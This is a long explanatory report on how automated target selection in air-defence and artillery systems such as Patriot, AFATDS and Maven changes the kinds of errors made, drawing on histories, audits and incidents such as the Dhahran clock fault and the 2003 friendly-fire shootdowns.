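# Automated targeting in artillery and air defence: how errors change when people hand over target selection

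## What fire control does and what it means to hand over target selection

Fire control is the set of sensors, computers and procedures used to choose a target from the detected objects and aim a weapon at it. Gun batteries, missile batteries and warships all have some form of it. Aiming involves predicting where the target will be when the shell or missile arrives and pointing the weapon to hit it there. Computers took over most of this work decades ago. Target selection is the decision about which detected objects to attack. Automated targeting extends software to this decision, with a program that labels each object, estimates whose it is and ranks it against the others. A crew member may then have to approve the result, may only watch, or may have no part in it.

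The case for handing over target selection is mostly about time. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, US Naval Postgraduate School, 2020) describes crews who must decide faster than before, with more data and more equipment to manage. Much of the public groundwork on how target selection goes wrong is in *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions. The report's descriptions of equipment have aged much more than its reasoning.

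### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a missile battery is guarding an airfield and its radar picks up a distant echo. This is detection, and the crew knows only that something is out there. As more echoes arrive, the computer joins them into a track, a running record of one object's position and motion. If two aircraft fly close together and their echoes merge, or an aircraft passes behind a mountain, the track can be lost, along with whatever the crew had learned about the object. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the OTA report, explains that when a separate echo reappears, the radar cannot show whether it belongs to an aircraft it had tracked from an enemy airfield.

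The next step is classification, which determines whether the object is an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Identification then determines whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. If several tracks look hostile, a person or a computer must rank them by urgency and assign a weapon to each. The process can stop here, because the crew may be certain that an aircraft is hostile but have no weapon that can reach it. Otherwise, the battery fires after authorisation. A battery of Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, calculates an intercept point before launch and radios corrections to the missile in flight. The missile's own radar tracks the target in the final stage. The crew then assesses whether the shot worked and whether to fire again.

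Other writers divide the sequence differently. Jones and colleagues use the military's list of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, while OTA uses detecting, classifying, deciding and attacking. The number of steps matters little. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, another OTA chapter, the steps are worth separating because correct information at any one of them could have stopped most attacks on one's own side. The chapter cites a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or a perfect means of telling friend from foe was enough to eliminate such attacks.

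Computers have long handled aiming and the intercept calculation, and few people would want to take those tasks back. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that the interceptor and its target both move very fast, so a person in that part of the process only adds delay. According to the same article, people are kept elsewhere in the sequence to prevent mistaken shots. Software is now taking over the classifying, identifying and ranking of targets, although some air-defence systems have worked this way for decades. The worst mistakes also start in these steps. *Avoiding Fratricide* observes that modern ordnance nearly always goes where the crew aims it, and that in the overwhelming majority of friendly-fire cases the crew aimed at the wrong thing.

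### What is it, and whose is it?

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) lists "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" as separate questions in Patriot's decision cycle. The distinction is useful because a system can get either one right and the other wrong. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

In the Gulf War of 1991, a vehicle's type did not always show which side it was on. Syria, fighting on the American side, used the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France, another American ally. Even a classifier that identified all these types correctly would not have helped a crew decide whether to shoot. Some sensing methods are inherently limited in this way. Radar waves that bounce off the spinning fan blades of a jet engine return with a slight, characteristic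 shift in frequency, which can reveal the type of engine. That should at least distinguish a fighter from a transport, but not necessarily a military transport from an airliner, since the C-17 military transport and the Boeing 757 use the same engine.

People who interpret reconnaissance photographs assume that any vehicle parked deep inside enemy country belongs to the enemy, so they put all their effort into identifying its type. A crew in combat needs to know which side a vehicle belongs to, but may not much care whether it is a truck or a tank.

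A classification error can also lead to an identification error. In March 2003, during the Iraq War, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which is designed to destroy air defences. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. Once the system had labelled the track as an incoming missile, the crew had little reason to check whether it was a friendly aircraft.

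### How IFF works, and why silence proves little

The main electronic aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange between an interrogator on the battery or ship and a transponder on a friendly aircraft. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar. When the radar finds an object, the interrogator sends a coded query along that bearing. The transponder checks the query and, if it is valid, transmits a short coded reply in every direction. The battery's equipment matches the reply to the radar track by its direction and marks the track as a friend on the screen. In the encrypted military mode, the transponder ignores any query that lacks the right code. Civil airliners use the same family of signals without encryption, with 4,096 possible replies, and air traffic controllers use these to identify flights on their screens.

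So IFF can identify only friends. A reliable reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but, in the words of *Avoiding Fratricide*, "lack of response is not positive evidence that it is an enemy". The silent aircraft may be neutral, or it may be a friend whose transponder is missing, broken, jammed or switched off. Several experienced pilots told OTA that in the Vietnam War they turned their transponders off as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and give them away.

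When an aircraft doesn't answer an identification request, how worried the crew should be depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything in the sky. In an invented case with 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones, suppose 2 per cent of the friendly aircraft and all of the hostile ones fail to answer. The battery then sees 20 silent friendly aircraft and 10 silent hostile ones, so a silent aircraft is twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. OTA reached the same conclusion without using numbers. It reasoned that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing.

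Crews have to fill the gap with other evidence, such as flight corridors, reports from headquarters, the direction an object came from and what it is flying with. Under one rule, which OTA says is called "guilt by association", crews treat every aircraft in a formation as hostile if one of them is. This usually works, but it fails when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy.

### Who takes the decision

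Hawley describes control as a continuum, and gives names to several points on it.

- **Manual control:** people do most or all of the task.
- **In-the-loop control:** people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions.
- **Supervisory control**, also called on-the-loop: the system runs everything automatically, while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. Where the monitoring is loose, Hawley calls the system near-autonomous.
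- **Autonomy:** the system runs without human guidance, and nobody is able to intervene.

In semi-automatic mode, a form of in-the-loop control, the system recommends a target and fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, which is supervisory control, the system fires unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, confused or absent, the system will fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

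Hawley warns that these definitions may differ from official ones. The US Army's air-defence manual, as Brookings quotes it, uses "manual mode" for an arrangement in which automated systems still detect and track the targets and a person decides whether to fire, which most people would call half automated. The labels also don't describe what the crew actually does. Hawley judges that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to. Part of the reason is automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than the evidence justifies.

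### Automatic at one stage, manual at the next

Software can take over one part of a task and leave the next part alone, which a single scale from manual to autonomous doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes dividing any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. Jones and colleagues applied the model to air defence, and it suits artillery as well. The table compares two typical arrangements.

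| Stage | Steps in the engagement | Missile battery in semi-automatic mode | Gun battery with a human observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect, track | Automatic | Manual: the observer watches the ground |
| Analysing it | Classify, identify | Mostly automatic; the crew can add outside information | Manual: the observer judges what and whose it is |
| Deciding | Rank, assign a weapon, authorise | The computer ranks and recommends; a person authorises | Manual |
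| Acting | Aim, fire | Automatic once authorised | The computer calculates the aim; the crew loads and fires |

Both batteries have a person in the loop, but they judge different things. The artillery observer looks at the target or an image of it. The missile operator looks at a symbol showing the computer's identification of the object and its side, and authorises or refuses fire on that basis. If the analysis is wrong, the operator can catch the mistake only with another source of information and the time to consult it. People therefore hand over target selection largely at the second stage, before anyone decides whether to fire. A rule that a human must approve every shot applies only to the third stage.

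### The ways it can go wrong

A false engagement is a shot at something that is not a valid target, such as a friendly jet, an airliner, or a track with no real object behind it. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a false engagement in which the victim belongs to one's own or allied forces. In the 1991 Gulf War it accounted for 35 of 148 American combat deaths, or 24 per cent. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that the same 35 deaths equal well under one per cent of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed. Friendly-fire rates can be compared only if they are calculated the same way.

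Friendly fire can happen without an automated battery. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, at first attributed the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait to Kuwaiti air defences (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter suspect a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reported that an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment calls "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". On present evidence, neither case supports any conclusion about automated ground batteries.

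Stricter rules for firing reduce fratricide but let more enemies through, so total losses are lowest somewhere between no precautions and very strict ones. Let *p* be the chance that a track is hostile, *M* the loss from letting a hostile one through and *F* the loss from shooting a friend. To minimise expected loss, a crew should fire when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50 per cent. If *M* is nine times *F*, it falls to 10 per cent.

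If the silent track has one chance in three of being hostile, a crew with the first threshold holds fire and a crew with the second shoots. Rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, differ in the same way. OTA describes the US Navy's wartime rule that an aircraft approaching a carrier must show that it is friendly, or at least not threatening, since one attacker getting through could disable the ship. Forces defending a wide area with several layers of defence assume the reverse, because the next layer can deal with whatever the first lets pass. Software that ranks and recommends targets also needs a threshold, and people have to choose it before the battle, when they can only guess at the base rate.

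### Seconds in the air, minutes on the ground

Air defence and artillery follow the same sequence but differ in how long it takes. An air-defence crew may have only seconds. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in them, which is the field's strongest argument for automatic mode. Haste also makes identification worse. In air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons make identification errors most often, and they cannot engage a jet until it is very close. But air defenders have a fairly empty background, objects whose motion gives some clue to what they are, and friendly aircraft that usually carry a transponder.

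Artillery crews usually have minutes to decide, and their targets are on the ground among rocks, buildings, civilians and other vehicles. Friendly ground forces seldom send an electronic reply to identify themselves. In 1993, OTA called identification equipment for ground forces primitive compared with that of air forces. Ground units have relied mainly on knowing where everyone is supposed to be, which can mislead them. In 1991, American troops mistook some lost American armoured personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the vehicles were cutting across the general direction of the advance.

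Gun crews also rarely see what they shoot at. A forward observer decides whether the target is friend or foe and radios the answer to the crew, who cannot check it. In that sense, gunners handed over target selection long before targeting software existed. Misplaced fire in the Second World War often came from an error typical of this arrangement, in which the observer gave the target's position correctly relative to his own but reported his own position wrongly. Navigation has improved a great deal since then, and OTA counted no artillery fratricides in the 1991 war. But better navigation only helps put the shell on the right coordinates, and crews still depend on someone else to know whose vehicle is there.

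## How automatic engagement was added to air-defence systems

Patriot had an automatic mode when it entered service in the early 1980s, but crews were initially told not to use it. The system was designed to shoot down aircraft, and the US Army later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles as well, a task crews could hardly do manually. By the Iraq War of 2003, the Army expected crews to trust the system without question.

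### Patriot's two modes

During a battle, the only manned part of a Patriot battery is the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. Inside, an officer and an enlisted soldier sit at two consoles and remotely control the radar and up to eight launchers. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual, describes Patriot as the first fully automated, software-driven weapon in American air defence.

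Operators choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures. Even in automatic mode, they can override the computer and engage targets themselves. Identification has a separate automatic or manual setting, so a crew in semi-automatic mode could still be relying on the computer to identify targets.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before it, according to Hawley, who worked on studies for Patriot's development from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Automatic mode was a much bigger jump. Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where its engagement rules had come from, and the engineer named Safeguard, the first American system to go into operation against ballistic missiles. This is one engineer's answer, recalled decades later, but both systems do leave little to the crew.

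### A system built for nuclear war

Safeguard was an American system for protecting the bases of nuclear-armed Minuteman missiles from Soviet warheads. *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD System*, part of Bell Laboratories' history of the project, describes a plan for up to twelve sites. After a 1972 arms treaty and a decision by Congress, only one complex remained, in North Dakota, with a command centre in Colorado. Spartan interceptors met their targets above the atmosphere, and Sprint interceptors met theirs within it. Both types carried nuclear warheads. The computers had to send the radars new commands every few milliseconds.

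According to *Chapter 11. Data Processing System*, from the same history, those computers identified and tracked the threat, allocated interceptors, calculated where to intercept it, and issued the orders to launch and guide. People released the nuclear weapons, monitored the automatic operation and could take manual control if required. Commanders used coded messages to grant or withdraw the authority to fire. Once Safeguard had a green light, Hawley writes, "the computer fought the air battle". The main human decision thus came before the battle and covered all of it.

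Engagements are so short that the engineers had little choice but to automate them. In *Early Gaming at Lincoln Laboratory*, Delaney (2019) recalls how hard it was to write rules that a computer could follow. Delaney worked on the problem in the 1960s at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre studying how such a system should decide when to launch. Between 1966 and 1968, the laboratory tested its ideas in three-day games. A defending team wrote its decision rules in advance, with a numerical threshold for every step. Umpires then gave the team radar reports and asked what it would do next.

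In the first game, the defenders could not get their rules to work. They repeatedly tried to start a track or predict where the object would land, and argued with the umpires for several hours. The umpires eventually admitted that they had been supplying radar echoes from the moon, like those a real American early-warning radar had once picked up. The team had rules for telling a missile from a satellite, but apparently had none for identifying the moon.

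### Why the borrowed rules were brittle

Hawley calls systems with this weakness "brittle". They work well on the cases their designers had in mind but become unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, because their rules have little room for anything between yes and no. In practice, the operators have to handle the unclear cases, if they have enough time and expertise.

Hawley thinks Safeguard's level of automation suited its purpose. It would have fought at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a track is much easier to misread. For example, a damaged friendly fighter might return outside its assigned corridor, descending fast, with its transponder dead. Under a simple set of rules, each of those facts would make it look more like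 an enemy. An experienced officer might guess what had happened and ask headquarters before doing anything else.

An officer can only do that if the system allows it. Hawley also complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. Operators can override the result or change modes, but they have few "decision leverage points", places where they can influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement.

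During Patriot's development, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of operating. Early studies indicated that it did not suit fighting conventional aircraft, as did the guidance issued with the first batteries. The mode stayed in the software because it was already available from Safeguard and because the Army thought it might be useful in some situations in a war with the Soviet Union. Hawley still accepts part of that argument, because a crew that insists on approving every shot may be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

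### Ballistic missiles and the 1991 war

The Army began adapting Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles soon after fielding it. *Patriot*, a history of the system by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dates the first upgrade, a set of software changes called PAC-1, to 1986. An upgraded Patriot intercepted a Lance missile in a test that September, and the Army deployed PAC-1 in July 1988. A second upgrade, PAC-2, changed the interceptor's fuse, warhead and guidance to deal with more capable missiles. The Army fielded the PAC-2 interceptor during the deployment to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual.

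These upgrades changed what the crew could usefully do. Patriot's designers had planned for aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, but the Scuds Iraq fired in 1991 came in at about 3,750. Semi-automatic mode did not give crews enough help at that speed, so they switched to automatic. Hawley dates the era of "lethal autonomy" to the first Scud they engaged this way. He also mentions several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode, caused by misclassified or misidentified tracks. None ended in a shootdown.

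Patriot's performance against the Scuds is still disputed. CSIS notes that the PAC-2 warhead sometimes failed to destroy an incoming missile completely and that later studies of the system's performance were inconclusive. The Army was nevertheless very pleased with Patriot after the war and, in Hawley's account, its self-congratulation led it to rely on automatic mode more than was justified. This new confidence was therefore based on a disputed record against one kind of target, which was little guide to how the system would treat friendly aircraft.

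### The failure at Dhahran

In the worst Patriot failure of the war, the system did not engage a Scud that hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the attack wounded 97 others and that no Patriots were fired. Six batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports. Alpha Battery, which was assigned to the air base, had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

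*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the computer handled time. The radar first searches its entire beam for something that looks like a Scud. When it finds one, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only what appears in a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the prediction is far enough off, the Scud is outside the gate and the computer doesn't process it.

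Patriot's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits for it and cut off the rest. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small.

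Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. Over the 3,600,000 ticks in 100 hours, this adds up to 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this error would move the range gate.

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

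Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which would happen after about 20 hours. By 100 hours the shift was five times as large. The distances in GAO's table imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere in the same report, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres, which is still far too large for the system to track the missile.

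Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and a clock that always runs slow by one part in a million gets that interval wrong by only one part in a million, so the error should have cancelled out. Skeel inquired further and found that the code had been slightly wrong for years, but the error had stopped cancelling and become dangerous because of an upgrade. To handle fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but not in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was now subtracting a less accurate time for one pulse from a more accurate time for another, so the whole accumulated error of 0.34 seconds went into the result.

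The Army had also changed how it used Patriot. The designers expected a battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed in permanent positions and could run for days. Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.

On 11 February, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they never used the data to calculate how many hours the system could run before it stopped working. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

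The Israeli data existed because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. *Patriot Air Defense System* lists a built-in data recorder among the control station's equipment.

Putting Alpha Battery in semi-automatic mode would probably not have saved the barracks. Operators in that mode choose among targets that the computer has already processed, and the computer was searching the wrong place for this one. Requiring a person to approve each shot helps prevent false engagements, but it doesn't help when a threat never appears on the screen.

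### A new job with the old training

The crew's work changed one upgrade at a time. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviewed two decades of the Army's assessments under MANPRINT, its programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The review concluded that developers and users had moved "by degrees" from a system that people operated to one that people supervised. Each addition responded to a harder threat. The Army kept testing Patriot, staffing it and training its operators as if they were still doing the older job.

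Hawley argues that automation increases the need for training, because an operator who has to catch the computer's mistakes must understand how it reaches its decisions as well as which buttons to press. The developers had assumed that automation would reduce this need. After the 1991 war the Army cut training and let its crews become less experienced. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. Training consisted largely of drills, which crews could perform perfectly without having to question a track.

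A series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and what they knew about it did not reach the training courses or the units' written procedures. They relied on operators to make up for the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether operators could. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after similar misclassifications.

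Hawley also criticizes his own profession. The early MANPRINT assessments concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and collected much of their evidence through questionnaires. Those methods suited a manually operated system, but the assessors kept using them after Patriot was no longer operated that way. When tests revealed human errors, the usual response was to call them isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

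The displays seem to have lagged too, although there is less public evidence for this. Bertuccelli (2004), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the console in a set of course slides, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, using manuals and other open sources but without access to crews. The slides describe a circular map on which operators could display defended areas, control zones, terrain and predicted intercept points, with missile status in a single colour underneath. Bertuccelli also found that the console simulators did not train crews for false targets. According to CSIS, the Army deployed an upgraded control station with new consoles in 2019.

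Hawley has a personal stake in this history, because he warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble, and was ignored. But others reached similar conclusions. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised the reliance on drills. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". It also wanted crews to train on confusing situations they had not been briefed on.

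### Joining separate radars and launchers

Automation can also enter an old system when its units are linked to share data. Patriot batteries have always shared some information. According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, a battalion centre coordinates up to six batteries. If the batteries lose contact with the centre, they can exchange tracks directly and combine their bearings to locate a target. Unlike in a lone battery, the software must then determine whether two radars reporting an aircraft in roughly the same place have detected one aircraft or two, and which report to use if they disagree.

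These problems continued after the 2003 war. Hawley observed an operational test of new Patriot software that the Army had written largely to fix the problems from Iraq. Dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost network links and simulated attacks on friendly aircraft all occurred far too often. The test unit had completed its training without reaching the intended performance standards, so the test could not cleanly separate the software's faults from the crews'.

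The US Army's more ambitious network is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). Before it, a Patriot launcher depended mainly on its own battery's radar. With IBCS, a relay brings in targeting data from other sensors, which the battery can use to complete an engagement with the same launchers and interceptors. According to CSIS, one operator in a Patriot crew approves the target and checks the rules of engagement, while another gives the launch command. With a network like this, the crew may be approving a shot at something their own radar has not detected, which puts them closer to the position of a gun crew firing on an observer's report.

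In December 2019 the Army used IBCS to shoot down two cruise-missile targets with PAC-2 interceptors. In August 2020, during a months-long trial with soldiers, it shot down two more with PAC-3 interceptors, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. These tests show that data from the network can be good enough to guide an interceptor, but not whether the network makes crews less likely to fire at a friendly aircraft, because the targets were meant to be shot down.

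Another test in 2020 shows how a new connection can fail. In February the Army fired two PAC-3 missiles at a short-range ballistic target, using track data from THAAD, a separate system that intercepts missiles at higher altitudes. A software error kept the missiles' seekers from starting to search for the target, and both missed. The Army repeated the test successfully in October.

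## How automated targeting is added to existing artillery

Armies can automate artillery targeting without changing the gun. A howitzer crew needs a direction and elevation, a type of shell and an order to fire, whether the target came from a soldier with binoculars or from a program. Armies add the software to the earlier steps, where people find targets, decide which matter most and choose a weapon for each.

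### The older chain

Three groups traditionally share the work of artillery fire. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, describes the forward observer as the eyes of the system, the fire direction centre as its brain and the firing unit as its muscle. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, a field manual, describes the same team and adds that the team needs adequate communications to work.

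The observer finds a target and asks for fire by radio in three short transmissions. The first gives the observer's call sign and the kind of mission, the second gives the target's location, and the third describes the target, such as five trucks refuelling in the open. After each one, the fire direction centre reads back what it heard so that the observer can correct mistakes. The observer must also warn the centre if the shells will probably land within 600 metres of friendly troops, and the centre then takes extra precautions.

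The Marines teach that this message is "a request, not an order". The centre decides how to attack the target and may pick a different shell from the one the observer wanted. It tells the observer which unit will fire, how many rounds to expect and any changes to the request, and this time the observer reads the message back. If the observer doubts the location, one gun fires single rounds while the observer corrects the aim, until the whole unit can fire. This saves ammunition but gives the enemy time to leave or take cover, so observers try to send a location accurate enough to skip this step.

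Each check catches a different mistake. Reading back catches a misheard number, and an adjusting round reveals a wrong location before the whole unit fires at it. Staff at the centre may notice that the target is close to friendly troops. But if the observer has mistaken a friendly truck for an enemy one, these checks are unlikely to help, because nobody else can see the truck.

Many targets also go up to a headquarters. According to Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army’s path to doubling lethality* (2025), the commander there sets priorities and the senior artillery officer advises on what the weapons can do. A lawyer considers the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians, and another team coordinates with aircraft. Staff keep turning their chairs to explain to each other what they are looking at, which is known as "swivel chairing". Much of the new software is meant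 to cut the delay this causes.

The US Army automated its artillery in roughly reverse order, starting with the steps closest to firing. According to Boutelle and Filak (1996), the artillery had a digital computer in the 1960s and a tactical fire direction system, TACFIRE, in the 1980s. The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) followed in the mid-1990s and also ranks targets and chooses weapons. Software that looks for targets came last.

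### Recognising objects in images

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a trial at an Army base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps checked the image and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The launcher was an existing model, and the new part was the program that found the tank.

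That work grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to the images and video its sensors collect. The corps developed an artillery version, the Maven Smart System, during the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, classes the Maven Smart System as a decision-support system. It highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, carries a strike request through the chain of command and passes the approved target to a firing unit. After the strike, analysts use it to examine the damage.

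The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists missile launch vehicles, towed guns, radars and ships among the equipment that the corps's recognition programs search for in ordinary and radar satellite images. Once a program has processed an image, its detections appear in Maven for the whole staff. The labels identify the type of equipment but not whose it is, which has to be determined from other evidence, such as where the object is and which units are supposed to be there.

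Maven also changes the human check. An observer searches the ground and decides what is there, while an analyst reviewing highlighted images mostly accepts or rejects what the program has found. The analyst can still stop a false engagement, and can do so much faster than by searching every image. A tank that the program missed is harder to catch, because people no longer do much of the searching and nothing draws the analyst's attention to it.

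Asgard, a British Army targeting network, can run its recognition software on the drone. According to Calibre Defence, the 4th Light Brigade tested the network in Estonia in May 2025 with drones already in service. Helsing's Altra software identified targets in the live video and sent a standard digital message that other systems could read. This prevents errors from mishearing coordinates read aloud, but it also removes the read-back, which gave a second person a moment to question the request.

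### How accurate the recognition is

*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* summarises the best-known figures, which come from press reports in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other surroundings.

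Taken at face value, the percentages mean the program would get 24 more objects wrong in every hundred than the analysts. They don't measure speed, which was the main reason for using the program, or how often it labelled something harmless as a target. A program that called every vehicle a tank would find all the tanks but be useless to a gunner. By Probasco's account, the corps was revising Maven in 90-day cycles, so the version behind these numbers is probably long gone, and they shouldn't be used to judge the software of late 2026.

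ARI, an American policy group, reported in 2026 that Maven's image recognition was initially trained only on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use when US forces tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine with it at the start of the Russian invasion. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

ARI, which is campaigning for legal limits on such systems, took this from a podcast interview. But soldiers described a similar problem to Probasco, saying that recognition got worse when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it. Retraining seems to help in both cases, but only after someone has seen the failure and collected new images. The software is therefore likely to perform worst in the first weeks of a war somewhere new, when crews also have the least experience of its mistakes.

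### Merging reports and ranking targets

Before AFATDS, artillery computers dealt with targets in the order they arrived. Boutelle and Filak describe how AFATDS compared each report with the commander's guidance and a list of high-payoff targets, the ones whose loss would help the commander's plan most. Important targets moved to the front of the queue. The software could do this with fairly simple if-then rules. People in the 1980s considered such rules artificial intelligence, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control*.

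The commander still decides what matters, but does so by setting a list of priorities before the reports come in. In the Safeguard missile defence system, the main human decision also came before the battle, though an artillery commander can change the list at any time. If the list is out of date, the computer will still apply it to every report.

Newer systems merge far more data before ranking it. In the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, forward observers use hand-held devices to collect data from sensors on the ground and in the air. The data goes into a single platform, where algorithms select what to publish on the headquarters' shared map (Bailey, 2026, *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*). Asgard does something similar with several companies' products, including Lattice, which moves data between the systems, and Sitaware, which gives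 the commander an overall picture from which to choose targets.

By 2026 the British Army was trying Asgard at a much larger headquarters, the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, which ran an exercise from a disused platform under Charing Cross station in London. *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), in the Army's magazine Soldier, reported that an intelligence analyst could use the software to reduce 1,000 images of enemy targets to "the 20 that matter". Staff in the older headquarters argued over priorities aloud, whereas an officer using Asgard sees a list of 20 and would have to search the other 980 images to find out whether the software had left out something important. A ranking mistake of this kind mainly causes missed engagements, which are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

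### Pairing each target with a weapon

AFATDS also chooses the weapon. It compares the guns, rockets and aircraft available, the ammunition they have left, what that ammunition can do to the target, and any limits the commander has set. Before it writes an order to fire for the selected unit, it checks the mission against a database of boundaries and restrictions, which staff used to do with paper charts.

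Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, followed one mission through the system. A sensor reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile. AFATDS checks the priority list and selects a weapon, but the weapon's path would cross an air corridor, so an amber warning appears on the operator's screen. The operator clicks "OK", which sends a message to the officers who coordinate with the air force. They approve or refuse the mission. If they approve it, it goes digitally to the firing unit.

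Two people handled that mission because its path broke a rule. Hughes added that the "optimum system" would need no operator at the headquarters, and that the designers had planned AFATDS to work this way. According to Boutelle and Filak, operators set the points at which a person has to step in, so a commander can approve every mission or let those that meet certain criteria go forward automatically. They wrote that against missiles such as Scuds, the system could match a weapon to the target in seconds with no human involved. Boutelle managed the project and Filak worked for a contractor, so their account is evidence of what AFATDS was designed to do, but it is little evidence of how units used it. The U.S. Army's *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* describes a later version in which operators could still set these intervention points.

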